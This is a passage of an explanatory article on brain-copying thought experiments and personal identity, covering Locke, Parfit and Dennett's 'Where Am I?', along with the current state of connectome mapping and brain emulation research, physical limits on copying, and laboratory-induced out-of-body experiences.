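# Copied brains, personal identity and simulated minds

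## What do brain-copying thought experiments ask?

Brain-copying thought experiments are imagined cases in which someone moves, records, rebuilds or replaces a person's brain, and the reader has to judge what has happened to the person. They belong mainly to the study of personal identity, the part of metaphysics about what people are and what it takes for a person to continue existing. Philosophers imagined similar cases long before the modern technology in these experiments. In the late seventeenth century, John Locke supposed in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* that a prince's soul, carrying the consciousness of the prince's past life, entered the body of a cobbler whose own soul had just left.

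Locke thought everyone can see that the resulting individual would be the same person as the prince and would answer only for the prince's actions. But he would still be the same man as the cobbler, as he would seem to everyone but himself. By "man" Locke meant a living human animal, which lasts as long as one continuous life runs through its changing matter. A person, for Locke, is a thinking being that can "consider itself as itself" at different times and places, and its consciousness of past actions makes them its own. In ordinary life "man" and "person" pick out the same individual, but in Locke's case we have to choose between them.

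Locke also imagined two consciousnesses sharing a body, one active by day and the other by night, with no communication between them. He thought the day-man and the night-man would be as distinct as Socrates and Plato. He then imagined one consciousness acting by turns in two bodies. He thought this would be a single person, much as someone who owns two suits of clothes is a single man.

### The main kinds of case

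Later writers have mostly replaced the travelling soul with the brain or a record of it. Six kinds of case recur, differing in how much of the original person (the source of the brain or record) carries over.

- In a brain transplant, surgeons move a living brain into another body. The person who wakes up has the memories that came with the brain, and is convinced of being the person it came from.
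- A brain in a vat has no body at all. Apparatus keeps the organ alive and feeds it the signals that a body would have sent.
- In a destructive scan and rebuild, one machine records the state of every cell while destroying the body, and another builds a perfect match from new matter. The best-known example is the Teletransporter of Derek Parfit, in *The Unimportance of Identity*, which sends the record to Mars by radio.
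- In gradual replacement, artificial parts take over from the brain's own parts a few at a time. Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, report that debates often credit this procedure with preserving identity while denying the same to destructive scanning, a preference that they reject.
- A scan can also become software. The usual name for moving a mind from a brain to a computer is "mind uploading", and David Chalmers's chapter *Uploading* (2014) covers destructive, gradual and nondestructive forms of it. A program that reproduces the working of a particular brain, in enough detail to behave as that brain would, is a whole brain emulation.
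- A duplicate runs in parallel when the recording leaves the original unharmed. One version, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, has a person step into a box marked "in" and lose consciousness for a moment. Two people then wake up in indistinguishable boxes, and each of them thinks, for the same reasons, that he or she is the one who stepped in.

### Four questions that the cases blur

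The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes personal identity as a collection of "largely independent" questions and says that many discussions leave it unclear which one is at stake. Brain-copying cases are especially prone to this confusion because one story can raise several questions at once, including four that need to be kept separate.

One question is where the self is, which hardly comes up until brain and body are separated. In Daniel Dennett's story "Where Am I?", a brain in a vat controls a body some distance away. Where the person is depends partly on what a person is. If people are brains, the person is in the vat, but this is less obvious if people are whole organisms, immaterial souls or bundles of mental events. Philosophers have defended all of these views without reaching a consensus.

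Another question is whether the copy is the same person as the original. Philosophers who ask this mean numerically identical, or one and the same, rather than qualitatively identical, or exactly alike. Parfit explains the difference with billiard balls. Two white balls may be qualitatively identical, but they are still two balls. If one is painted red, it is no longer qualitatively the same as before, but it is still the same ball. The remark that someone is "not the same person since her accident" uses both senses, since it means that one and the same woman has changed in character. Perfect likeness therefore does not by itself settle whether the copy and the original are the same person. It can help to ask how many people there are in the whole story.

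The identity question is also easy to confuse with a question about evidence. A court may rightly conclude from fingerprints that the accused is the burglar, but the fingerprints are not what makes him the burglar, since he could lose his hands and still be the same person. Similarly, a copy's sincere claim to remember the original's childhood might be evidence of who the copy is, but a further argument would be needed to show that having such memories is what makes someone that person.

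Another question is what matters in survival, meaning which relation to a future person makes it rational to care about that person as you care about yourself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a case in which surgeons are about to put your brain into someone else's head, and neither of you has any choice about it. The person who wakes up will be in terrible pain unless one of you pays a large sum beforehand. If you are both entirely selfish, which of you has a reason to pay? Many people would say whichever of you the resulting person will be. But some philosophers hold that you could have a purely selfish concern for a future person who is not you, provided that person inherits your mental life in the right way.

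The last question is whether the later being is conscious at all. Parfit illustrates it with a creature very unlike us, such as an insect or an extraterrestrial, that wriggles vigorously after what looks like an injury. Even if we know everything about its behaviour and nervous system, we can still ask whether it is in great pain or is like an insentient machine. Parfit finds it incredible that these could be two descriptions of the same state of affairs. But he argues that once we know exactly which parts of someone's body and mind will carry over, whether to call the result the same person is only a question about language. If both claims are right, whether the later being is the same person may be only a matter of word choice, but whether it is conscious is not.

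Two of Parfit's examples show that the questions about identity and consciousness can have different answers. In the simpler one, brain damage leaves a patient irreversibly unconscious while the heart and other organs keep working. The patient is still alive, so on any view that ties a person to a living body, the same individual still exists, but without any experience. Parfit sees no value in staying alive in that condition. Others disagree, and those who tie a person's existence to mental life would deny that the person is still there.

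In the other example, Parfit is partly paralysed and his identical twin is dying of a brain disease. Surgeons can graft Parfit's head onto his brother's body. If a person lasts exactly as long as his body, Parfit will die in this operation, and the man who wakes up will be his brother, wrongly believing that he is Parfit. Yet this man will have Parfit's brain, memories and plans, and will live as Parfit would have lived if doctors had cured his paralysis. Parfit concludes that he should accept the operation and that it doesn't matter whether the resulting person would be him. The philosopher Mark Johnston rejects this reasoning, arguing that replacing a body could matter precisely because it amounts to someone's ceasing to exist. A believer in the bodily view needs an argument like Johnston's, because "I should refuse" follows from "he will not be me" only with an extra premise about what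 is worth caring about.

### Physicalism, functionalism and consciousness

Three ideas from the philosophy of mind lie behind most of the disagreements. One is physicalism, the view that everything real, including the mind, is physical or depends entirely on what is physical. If physicalism is true, a scan that captures all the relevant physical facts has not missed a soul, but it does not follow that the copy is the original. Physicalists disagree about identity. Some think that each of us is a human animal and lasts as long as that animal does (animalism), while others think that we last as long as our mental life continues in the right way. A view of identity also does not settle whether physicalism is true. Parfit holds that a person's existence just consists in a body and a series of mental and physical events, but he points out that someone could agree and still deny that thoughts are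 merely changes in the brain. Locke also left open whether the thinking substance was material.

Functionalism is the view that mental states are defined by their causal roles, meaning what typically causes them, what they cause and how they interact. On a simple version, pain is the state that injury tends to produce and that in turn produces wincing, distraction and a wish for it to stop. Neurons play that role in people. If the role is all there is to being in pain, anything with the right internal organisation can be in pain, whatever it is made of. A functionalist therefore has a reason to expect an artificial system with the same organisation as a brain to have the same mental states. Whether a computer running a program really has that organisation or only represents it is a separate dispute.

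Many objections to functionalism concern phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience, such as what it is like to taste coffee or have a headache. A brick presumably has no such experience. A critic can grant that an emulation would solve problems, recall a childhood and complain of headaches, and still ask whether it would feel anything.

These views can be combined in more ways than one might expect. Animalism, for instance, is a view about what human people are, and it allows for other kinds of people, such as intelligent robots. An animalist could therefore accept functionalism and agree that an emulation of your brain would be a conscious person with your memories, but deny that this person would be you.

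### What an imagined case can test

Imagined cases are good for showing what a theory implies. According to one proposal, a past person is you if and only if you can now remember an experience that he or she had. Suppose a student pays a fine for overdue library books. Years later, as a lawyer, she remembers paying it. In old age she remembers her legal career but nothing of her youth. The proposal implies that the student is the lawyer and the lawyer is the old woman, but the old woman is not the student. That is impossible, because if *x* is *y* and *y* is *z*, then *x* is *z*. The case therefore shows, without any experiment, that the proposal fails as it stands.

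The cases can also reveal assumptions that people did not know they held. Parfit says he uses them to discover "not what the truth is, but what we believe". Readers who imagine an operation on themselves tend to expect a definite yes or no to "will that be me?", even when they know every fact about what the surgeons will do. Many of them also say, when asked, that they do not believe in the sort of indivisible soul that would guarantee such an answer. Parfit suspects that their beliefs are inconsistent, and ordinary life gives them little occasion to notice.

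People's beliefs about these cases are weak evidence about what people are, partly because they change with how a case is described. Bernard Williams imagined a procedure that exchanges all the memories, beliefs and character traits of two people. Described this way, the two seem to have swapped bodies. Van Cleave, in *Personal identity*, describes a version that suggests people stay with their bodies. In it, you learn that someone will torture you tomorrow, after wiping your mind of everything that makes you who you are. Most people would still be afraid. Yet one of the people in the exchange goes through this same wiping before receiving the other's memories.

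Some philosophers object that our concept of a person depends on ordinary facts, so we should not expect it to apply in stories that remove those facts. Parfit accepts this, and claims only that we can still learn about ourselves from our reactions. Imagination also cannot settle whether anyone could build the machine or whether we are biological organisms. If we are organisms, what it takes for us to survive may depend on what it takes for an organism to survive, and we cannot discover that by reflecting on the word "person". Locke thought his strange suppositions pardonable because we do not understand the thing in us that thinks, and he similarly conceded that we might find some of them absurd if we did.

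Carrying out the experiment would help less than one might hope, because anyone who woke up as an exact copy would believe they were the original, whether or not it was true.

### Ada's Monday and Tuesday

Suppose a machine scans the brain of a woman, Ada, at noon on Monday, and her copy wakes up at noon on Tuesday. The copy matches Ada as she was at the moment of the scan in every respect that could affect thought or behaviour. The last thing it seems to remember is lying down in the scanner. Versions of the case can differ on whether Ada survives the scan and whether the copy has a living brain or runs on a computer.

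If the scan has destroyed Ada's brain and only a record exists so far, where is she at midnight on Monday? If she is instead alive at home, does the record in the laboratory affect where she is?

When the copy wakes and says its name is Ada, is it the woman who lay down in the scanner, or someone exactly like her who has existed for a few seconds?

Suppose Ada learns on Monday morning that the copy will be in severe pain on Tuesday afternoon unless she pays to prevent it. Does she have the same kind of reason to pay as she would if the pain were going to occur in her own body, or only the kind she would have if it were going to happen to a stranger?

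And when the copy says on Tuesday afternoon that it hurts, does anything hurt?

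## Could a brain be copied exactly, and how far has anyone got?

Nobody has copied the brain of any animal well enough to make Ada's case a practical question. Neuroscientists have mapped the complete wiring of a worm and of a fruit fly, and computer models built from these maps reproduce a few behaviours. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work and estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide are directly pursuing brain emulation.

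They count a model as an emulation only if it behaves like the brain for the same internal reasons, at some chosen level of biological detail. They contrast this with a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

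### Recording a brain and running a model

One step in copying a brain is to record its structure. Technicians preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick and image them with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes (proofreading). The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections. The procedure destroys the brain, so present methods don't allow the version of Ada's case in which she goes home after the scan.

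A connectome shows how many synapses (contacts for passing signals) link one neuron to another, but not how strong each synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it or how easily the receiving neuron fires. Electron microscopes reveal little about chemistry, such as which receptors a synapse has. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can resolve synapses, can preserve some of this chemical information.

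The chemistry that a wiring map leaves out matters even in a worm. Researchers stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses.

Researchers also record the living brain's activity, which they must do before mapping the wiring if both records are to come from the same animal. These recordings supply values that the wiring leaves out and let researchers test the model. Electrodes can time individual spikes (the electrical pulses by which most neurons signal) to the millisecond, but only in hundreds or a few thousand neurons at once. Calcium imaging makes active neurons glow and can cover about a million of them, but in many neurons it is too slow to separate individual spikes. No one has recorded single spikes from more than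 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain. Recordings alone often fit several models, so experimenters also use light to switch chosen neurons on or off and see what changes.

The remaining step is to run a model. Its neurons can be simple units that fire at a threshold, or detailed reconstructions with many kinds of ion channel. Its synapses can have constant strengths or change with use, as they do in a brain that learns. The model also needs a real or simulated body to provide sensory input and carry out movements. A good match with recorded activity does not prove the model is right, because different combinations of neuron and synapse settings can produce similar overall activity.

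Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* lists the minimum requirements for a viable brain emulation: a wiring diagram, some non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with experience. No existing model has all of these.

### From worm to human

The table gives Zanichelli and colleagues' figures, except for the number of human neurons, which comes from Asimov Press. The data sizes are estimates for imaging at a resolution of 10 nanometres, except for the fish's, which is the size of an existing scan.

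| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded at once | Image data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Whole nervous system | About half the neurons | 4–12 terabytes |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, proofreading unfinished | Over 70,000 neurons, about once a second | About 15 terabytes |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain and nerve cord | Nearly the whole brain, but not neuron by neuron | About 80 terabytes |
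| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex | Up to a million neurons, twice a second | About 1 million terabytes |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of cortex, mostly not proofread | Very small regions, in patients | 2–2.8 billion terabytes |

A connectome, or map of neural connections, has not been enough by itself to reproduce the worm's behaviour in full. The worm's first connectome was published in 1986 after 15 years of work and was a composite of several animals. A recent model, BAAIWorm, includes 136 of the worm's 300 neurons and reproduces its zigzag crawl towards a chemical. The worm's genes also encode more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that adjust how neurons behave, and no simulation includes them.

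Mapping has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each neuron in the original worm connectome cost $16,500, against roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging plus $7–21 billion for proofreading. Asimov Press now estimates that about $100 million and five years could be enough. The savings would come from expansion microscopy, protein "barcodes" that give neurons different colours, and PATHFINDER, a Google program that does much of the proofreading.

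The newer figure is a projection. Mapping 70 million neurons for $100 million works out at about $1.40 each, roughly one-seventieth of the zebrafish price. A mouse brain would take more than 700 years at PATHFINDER's reported speed of 67,200 cubic microns an hour, so a five-year project would need a great deal of proofreading in parallel. Zanichelli and colleagues are more cautious, and expect a comprehensive mouse programme, which would involve more than the map, to cost between $100 million and billions.

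Recording brain activity is harder to scale up than mapping brain structure. Brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes cannot distinguish individual cells deeper than about 1 to 1.5 millimetres, and Zanichelli and colleagues foresee no method of recording every neuron in a mouse at once. They propose learning how structure determines activity in small animals, then using that to infer activity from structure in larger ones. The accuracy of a copy of a particular person would depend on how accurate such inferences were for that person's brain.

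Computers can already run models with as many neurons as a human brain. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China used 14,000 graphics processors to simulate about five minutes of activity in 86 billion neurons, at 1/120th of normal speed. But they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, and MRI cannot show individual cells. They also gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The model left out nearly everything that might distinguish that researcher's memories from anyone else's.

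### Has anyone uploaded a fly?

Claims of success have gone furthest with the fruit fly. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues built a model from the connectome of an adult female, with more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, which leak away over time, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. Every neuron has the same settings. The strength of each connection is its number of synapses multiplied by the same constant, and whether it excites or inhibits depends on the transmitter that the sending neuron is thought to use.

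That constant was the only value the team fitted. They chose it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube reached about 80 per cent of its maximum firing rate. They then switched neurons on or off in the model and compared the results with experiments on real flies, focusing on feeding and antenna grooming.

Zanichelli and colleagues, including Shiu, report that the model was right in 91 per cent of 164 experimental predictions. These predictions covered matters such as whether a particular neuron is needed for a response, mainly in two circuits that biologists already understood well. The score does not mean that the model reproduces 91 per cent of what a fly does. The model omits direct electrical connections and most of the effects of neuromodulators, and its neurons are silent until something stimulates them. Its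 connection strengths also stay constant, so it cannot learn.

The simple model still did impressively well, which suggests that wiring explains much of how these two circuits work. This may not hold for people. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, points out that fly brains are very similar from one fly to the next and that their wiring drives their function, whereas much of the mammalian cortex's function comes from learning.

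In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a brain model controlling a simulated fly body. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, called the result "a real uploaded animal", as quoted in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026). The brain model was based on Shiu's, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, and the new part was the link to the body, whose code Eon had not released. The company also said it would emulate a mouse brain within two years. Its technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest and describes the fly as a work in progress and "a first step".

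Critics asked how the model could control the body when it seemed to have no equivalent of a spinal cord. They also asked, in *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, whether the model showed the activity pattern a real fly uses to track its heading. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation research, called for agreed criteria for success.

In response, Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her colleagues made a network based on a worm's connectome control a simulated fly body, as described in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. If deep learning can get a worm's wiring to move a fly's body, lifelike movement is weak evidence that a model works like a fly's brain.

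On 3 September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the publication of a better map, the connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system. It has about 166,000 neurons and includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. Within days, people were posting videos of virtual flies playing the rhythm game Beat Saber, running Doom and controlling a robot.

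Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that no one had uploaded a fly. Most lacked a complete loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly's creator said it had been overtrained on one track and could not play others. The fly also made little use of what it saw. Other projects added a flexible trained program to the connectome or trained the connectome's own connections. Mineault says that in these projects "the connectome is beside the point". Getting an intact connectome to sense and act remains a research problem.

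Unlike Ada's copy, these models may also fail to capture an individual's habits. Even genetically identical flies have lasting habits of their own, such as a tendency to turn left or right. Researchers have tested the Shiu model against flies in general, not against the habits of the one fly whose brain they sliced. A model could pass every such test without being a copy of any particular fly.

### Does physics forbid an exact copy?

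Better technology might close these gaps, but physics sets one limit. Knight (2025), in *The Incompatibility of Special Relativity and Conscious State Duplication*, criticizes philosophers for discussing exact physical copies without saying what these would be. In classical physics, an exact copy would require infinitely precise measurements. In quantum physics, the no-cloning theorem rules out any machine that can copy an arbitrary unknown state.

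For the proof, suppose a machine can copy two different states, A and B, turning A into AA and B into BB. Quantum systems can be in combinations of states, such as A + B (leaving out a scaling factor). Quantum processes are linear, which means that the result for a combination is the combination of the results for its parts. The machine must therefore turn A + B into AA + BB. But two copies of A + B would be (A + B)(A + B), which is AA + AB + BA + BB. This is a different state, so the machine has failed to copy A + B.

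The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from copying a known state, or ordinary information such as a file or a connectome. It also allows an unknown state to move from one system to another, as long as the first system loses it. So if being Ada depended on an unknown quantum state, a machine might still be able to send her to Mars, but it could not also leave her at home.

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses the no-cloning theorem as part of a larger speculation about free will and whether people are predictable even in principle. He says he remains sceptical of the resulting picture. According to Knight, his point about copying is that if duplicating someone's subjective identity required detail down to the quantum level, the theorem could explain why nobody can be duplicated.

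The usual reply is that people survive constant changes to the exact quantum state of their brains. Molecules collide, ions drift through membranes and cells replace their proteins, so each state is gone almost at once. Ada still has her memories and character a second later, and nobody thinks someone else has taken her place.

A defender of the quantum view could answer that Ada survives these changes because each state of her brain develops from the one before, and that a copy has no such history. This may be a good reason to deny that the copy is Ada, but it would apply equally to a perfect copy, so it doesn't depend on no-cloning. A chance quantum event might also occasionally tip a decision. The copy might then choose differently from Ada, but so might Ada if she could live through the same moment twice.

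### Knight's argument from relativity

Knight argues that conscious states cannot be copied even if they have nothing to do with quantum physics. He shows that three assumptions conflict:

- Supervenience: some limited physical state, such as the state of a brain, is enough by itself to produce a person's conscious state.
- Identity: the conscious state belongs to a particular person, and so do the conscious states that develop from it.
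- Copiability: the same physical state can occur elsewhere without interfering with other instances of it.

Suppose a machine reads and destroys Alice's state, then recreates it in two places too far apart for light to travel between them during the experiment. Under the first two assumptions, the person in each place is Alice. Both open their eyes and see different things, which raises the question of which view Alice experiences.

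It cannot be neither, because each physical state is enough to produce her whatever happens elsewhere. Knight says it cannot be both, because what she experiences in each place depends only on the physical state there. It cannot be just one, because nothing could settle which. Which copy came first could not settle it, for instance, because according to relativity, observers moving differently can disagree about the order of two such distant events. When one copy comes after the other, Knight argues, settling which one it is would require later events to affect earlier ones.

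He concludes that either Identity or Copiability is false. He keeps Identity, partly because a scientist who did not expect to be the same person throughout an experiment would have no reason to trust its result. Since software can always be copied, he infers that no one could upload him to a digital computer.

The argument is weakest where it rules out "both". Alice might have one experience in each place without having a single experience that includes both. Knight's point about distance rules out only a combined experience. One can still doubt that a person could be in two places this way, but that doubt would be just as strong if the copies were in the same room.

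Science also requires only that a scientist last through an experiment, which she can do by living one continuous life. It doesn't follow that a matching brain built elsewhere would be the same scientist. Knight accepts that if being the same person requires being the same physical thing, conscious states cannot be copied. But in that case his conclusion means only that the copy would be someone else. It leaves open whether anyone could build a being who matched Ada and sincerely believed she was Ada, which is all the thought experiments assume.

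### How exact does the copy have to be?

Ada's copy is supposed to match her in every respect that could affect thought or behaviour. If this included every chance event that might someday change a decision, the no-cloning theorem could be an obstacle. A more reasonable standard is that the copy should differ from Ada at noon no more than Ada herself does a moment later, after her molecules have jostled about. Ada survives differences of that size, so they cannot stop the copy from being her.

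Some cases need less than an exact copy, and a brain transplant needs no copy. For two people to wake up unable to tell which of them is the original, they only have to match in what they can remember and notice. In gradual replacement, an artificial neuron has to affect the rest of the brain as the old one did, but it can work differently inside.

No one yet knows how much biological detail a copy would need. Zanichelli and colleagues say experts disagree about whether a faithful emulation would need only neurons and their connections or would also have to include individual molecules, and that only experiments can settle the question.

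## Where is the self when brain and body are apart?

A brain could be separated from its body without being copied, so the limits on copying do not affect the question of where the separated person would be. The best-known treatment of this question is *Where Am I?* (Dennett, 1978), a comic story that the American philosopher Daniel Dennett tells as something that happened to him. He improvised the first version for students at Vassar College in 1976.

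### Yorick, Hamlet, Fortinbras and Hubert

The Pentagon asks Dennett to retrieve a nuclear warhead stuck a mile under Tulsa, Oklahoma. The warhead's radiation damages brain tissue but apparently nothing else, so he has to leave his brain behind. Surgeons in Houston move it to a vat. Wherever they cut a nerve, they fit two radio transceivers, one on the brain and one on the stump in the empty skull, so that every signal still gets through. They tell him to think of the operation as stretching his nerves.

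When Dennett wakes up, he walks to the vat and looks at his own brain. He turns off its transmitter, and his body slumps until a technician turns the transmitter back on. As a physicalist, he believes that his thoughts are happening in the vat. But when he tries to think "here I am, in the vat, being stared at by my own eyes", he can't convince himself, because "here" keeps meaning where he is standing. He names the brain Yorick and the body Hamlet, and keeps "Dennett" for himself.

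He flies to Tulsa and starts work on the warhead. Then the radio links fail one after another. He goes deaf, loses his voice and the use of his right hand, and goes blind. When the last link breaks, it seems to him that he is in Houston without a body, rather than buried in Oklahoma. The support team plays Brahms directly into his auditory nerve and later puts him to sleep for most of a year.

Dennett wakes up with a new body, Fortinbras. On a visit to the vat he turns off Yorick's transmitter again, and this time nothing happens. The technicians explain that before the first operation they had built a computer duplicate of his brain, called Hubert, which is now controlling Fortinbras. Hubert receives the same incoming signals as Yorick, and when the technicians compared the two over days and weeks, their outputs were identical. A master switch passes control from one to the other, and Dennett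 can't detect any difference even when he flips it mid-sentence. He takes the switch home, its two positions deliberately unmarked.

At the end of the story he flips the switch in front of an audience, and the next words out of his mouth are "Thank God!" The speaker, who does not know whether he is Yorick or Hubert, explains that the two had drifted slightly out of step two weeks earlier and that the difference had quickly grown. Since then he has felt everything that happened to the body without being able to control it, "hearing my own voice say things I didn't mean to say".

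### Body, brain or point of view?

Beside the vat, Dennett considers three places where he might be. The first is wherever his body, Hamlet, is. He rejects this because of brain transplants. If Tom and Dick exchange brains, the man with Dick's old body will say that he is Tom. Dennett believes him, and remarks that in a brain transplant one would rather be the donor than the recipient. An animalist could deny that the man is Tom.

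If Dennett goes wherever his brain goes, he is in the vat. But he seems to be outside it, looking in and planning lunch. He admits that this begs the question, so he tries an argument from law. Suppose he robs a bank in California. If California jails his body, Hamlet, his brain, Yorick, stays comfortable in Texas. If Texas jails Yorick instead, Hamlet can sail to Rio, and Dennett says he would consider himself free. He infers that a state could not put him in an institution by putting only Yorick there.

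Dennett's sense of freedom doesn't show that he is outside the vat. Prison works by limiting what people can do and perceive, and a prisoner who could operate a body anywhere in the world would hardly feel those limits, wherever he was.

Dennett prefers the answer that a person is wherever his point of view is. This seems to make it impossible to be wrong about where you are, although people often get lost. Dennett replies that someone lost in a wood still knows that he is here, in the familiar surroundings of his own body. He finds it harder to account for workers who handle dangerous materials with mechanical arms. They can feel the weight and slipperiness of the containers, as if they were inside the sealed chamber they are looking into. With some effort they can shift their point of view between the chamber and their own bodies, but Dennett thinks it would be extravagant to say that they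 are travelling back and forth.

On the way to Tulsa, Dennett decides that he is in two places, like someone with one foot in Connecticut and the other in Rhode Island. The more obviously true this seems, the less important the question seems to him. This is understandable, because anyone who already knows where his brain and body are and what he can see learns nothing from hearing that he is in two places. But he is not quite satisfied, because it seems undeniable to him that in some sense he, "and not merely most of me", is going underground.

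When the links between his brain in Houston and his body in Tulsa fail, Dennett offers a mock proof that the soul is immaterial. He has apparently moved from Tulsa to Houston at the speed of light without gaining any mass, which no physical thing could do. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Dennett*, a handout for a philosophy course, compares this with a treaty that changes a country's location. Nothing has to travel when a border moves. Similarly, if Dennett was a scattered object, he lost a large part of himself when the links failed, and the rest of him was already in Houston. If he was his brain, he had been in Houston all along.

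### The unnoticed passenger

For two weeks, nothing Fortinbras did revealed the second mind. While Yorick and Hubert were synchronised, their outputs matched and so could not show whether there was one mind or two. After they diverged, comparing their outputs would have revealed the difference, but only one of them was connected to the body's muscles and nobody was checking the other. A body's behaviour therefore doesn't show how many minds are receiving its signals.

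The story cannot show that there would be a second mind, because Dennett wrote one into it. Either Hubert, the program, gave the lecture and Yorick, the brain, made the outburst, or the other way round. A reader who takes both speakers to be conscious has already accepted that a program can be conscious, which many philosophers deny.

The ending also exposes a limit of the point-of-view answer. Both subjects see and hear the lecture hall through the same eyes and ears, so on that answer they are in the same place. It may tell us where each of them is, but it can't tell us that there are two. (If each had a body of his own, there would also be two claimants to Dennett's name, his salary and his wife.)

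### Sanford's robot

In *Where Was I?*, a sequel by the philosopher David Sanford, NASA tries again, but the technicians leave Sanford's brain in his body. He stays in Houston with small screens over his eyes, earphones, and a film on his skin that reproduces the feel of whatever a distant robot touches. Another layer makes the robot copy his movements and lets him feel the resistance it meets. The robot, which has no living parts, goes down under Tulsa and recovers the warhead.

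Following Dennett's example, Sanford calls his body David and the robot Hawley. He can't be wherever Hawley is, because the robot has since gone to a museum without him. Also, when technicians switch him between three robots, he seems to jump between places without crossing the space that separates them.

He is also dissatisfied with the idea that he is wherever David is. He has not seen David since the mission, and the technicians have blocked the sensations of breathing and chewing. For all he knows, David is dead and a computer is doing his thinking. This tempts him towards an invalid argument in the style of Descartes, that he is not David because he can doubt that David exists but cannot doubt that he himself sees and thinks. The argument is invalid because you can doubt that whoever wrote an anonymous letter is in the room without doubting that your brother is, even if your brother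 wrote it.

Sanford is inclined to place himself at his point of view, where the robot is. He doesn't want to say that he is a robot, so he prefers to think that he and the robot are two things in one place. Then the project director has him watch in a mirror as technicians unzip the robot's outer layers, and he sees himself inside. Two days earlier, while he slept, they had mounted the cameras and microphones on his own suit, so he had been walking around in a robot costume.

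Sanford's experience had given him no way to tell the costume from a robot in another room. During the mission, his brain and body were both in Houston, and most people would say that he was there too, operating a machine. But he felt that he was with the robot, much as Dennett felt that he was outside the vat. So this feeling is poor evidence that a person is in a different place from his brain. Sanford still regards his location during the mission as a puzzle.

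Dennett's afterword to Sanford's story describes a real device of this kind. Steve Moulton, an engineer at the electronics company Philco, put a television camera on a roof and linked it to a helmet with a screen, so that the camera turned with the wearer's head. Wearers felt as if they were standing on the roof looking out over Philadelphia, and they found it unnerving to lean forward. When Moulton made the camera turn twice as far as the head, they felt as if their necks were made of rubber.

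### A centre of narrative gravity

In *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, Dennett (1992) questions whether a self is the kind of thing that has an exact location. He compares it to a chair's centre of gravity, which has a position but no mass or colour. Physicists use this abstraction because it helps them predict when the chair will fall over. Even if a machine's centre of gravity always coincided with a particular iron atom, it would be a mistake to say the two were the same thing.

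On this view, a self is an abstraction we use to make sense of people. It is the main character in the story formed by a person's words and actions. Dennett imagines a robot that isn't conscious but prints out the adventures of someone called Gilbert. If you hit the robot with a baseball bat, Gilbert is soon hit in the story by someone who looks like you. If the robot gets locked in a cupboard, it prints "Help me!", and later prints a thank-you note from Gilbert to whoever lets it out. We would soon find it natural to explain the robot's behavior by talking about Gilbert, though no part of the machine is Gilbert.

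Critics have taken this to mean that selves are not real. In *Artifactual selves*, Dennett (2016) replies to one of them, Lynne Rudder Baker, that the self is an abstraction, like the Equator, and not an illusion.

If three people are sitting on a park bench, Dennett says, there are three selves in a row, about equally far from the fountain they are facing. Brain research might narrow down the location somewhat, but nobody will ever identify a single cell as the self. This would explain why the story has no clear answer. We normally locate people by their bodies, brains and viewpoints, which are all in the same place, and we have no settled practice for when they separate. The jump to Houston is no longer mysterious either, because a centre of gravity can also move without passing through the points between, as a jug's does when you stick chewing gum on its handle.

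The trapped passenger is harder to fit into this account. Dennett allows that one body can have two selves when its words and actions make more sense as two stories than as one. But for two weeks no observer had any reason to tell a second story about Fortinbras, even though someone was miserable. Dennett could answer that people also interpret themselves, so the passenger was his own audience. That reply preserves the second self, but it makes the self depend on what is going on inside the passenger, regardless of how anyone else could interpret it.

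Sebo (2013), in *The Self as a Center of Psychological Gravity*, thinks the self is usefully compared to a centre of gravity, but that Dennett's narrative version realises only part of the comparison's potential. He proposes a centre of psychological gravity instead. This version could presumably count the passenger's thoughts and feelings directly, whether or not they formed a story.

### Moving the felt self in the laboratory

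About one person in ten has an out-of-body experience at some point, according to *LIVE-streaming 3D images*. These brief episodes, in which people seem to see the world from outside their bodies, are hard to study because they are unpredictable. In 2007 two research groups published ways of producing something similar in healthy volunteers.

Ehrsson (2007), in *The Experimental Induction of Out-of-Body Experiences*, seated 18 volunteers two metres in front of a pair of cameras and gave them headsets showing the cameras' view, so that each volunteer saw their own back. The experimenter touched the volunteer's chest with a rod, out of view, while moving another rod towards a spot just below the cameras, where the chest of someone sitting there would be. After two minutes, the volunteers tended to agree that they seemed to be sitting behind their own bodies, and to reject unrelated statements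 included to check for suggestibility.

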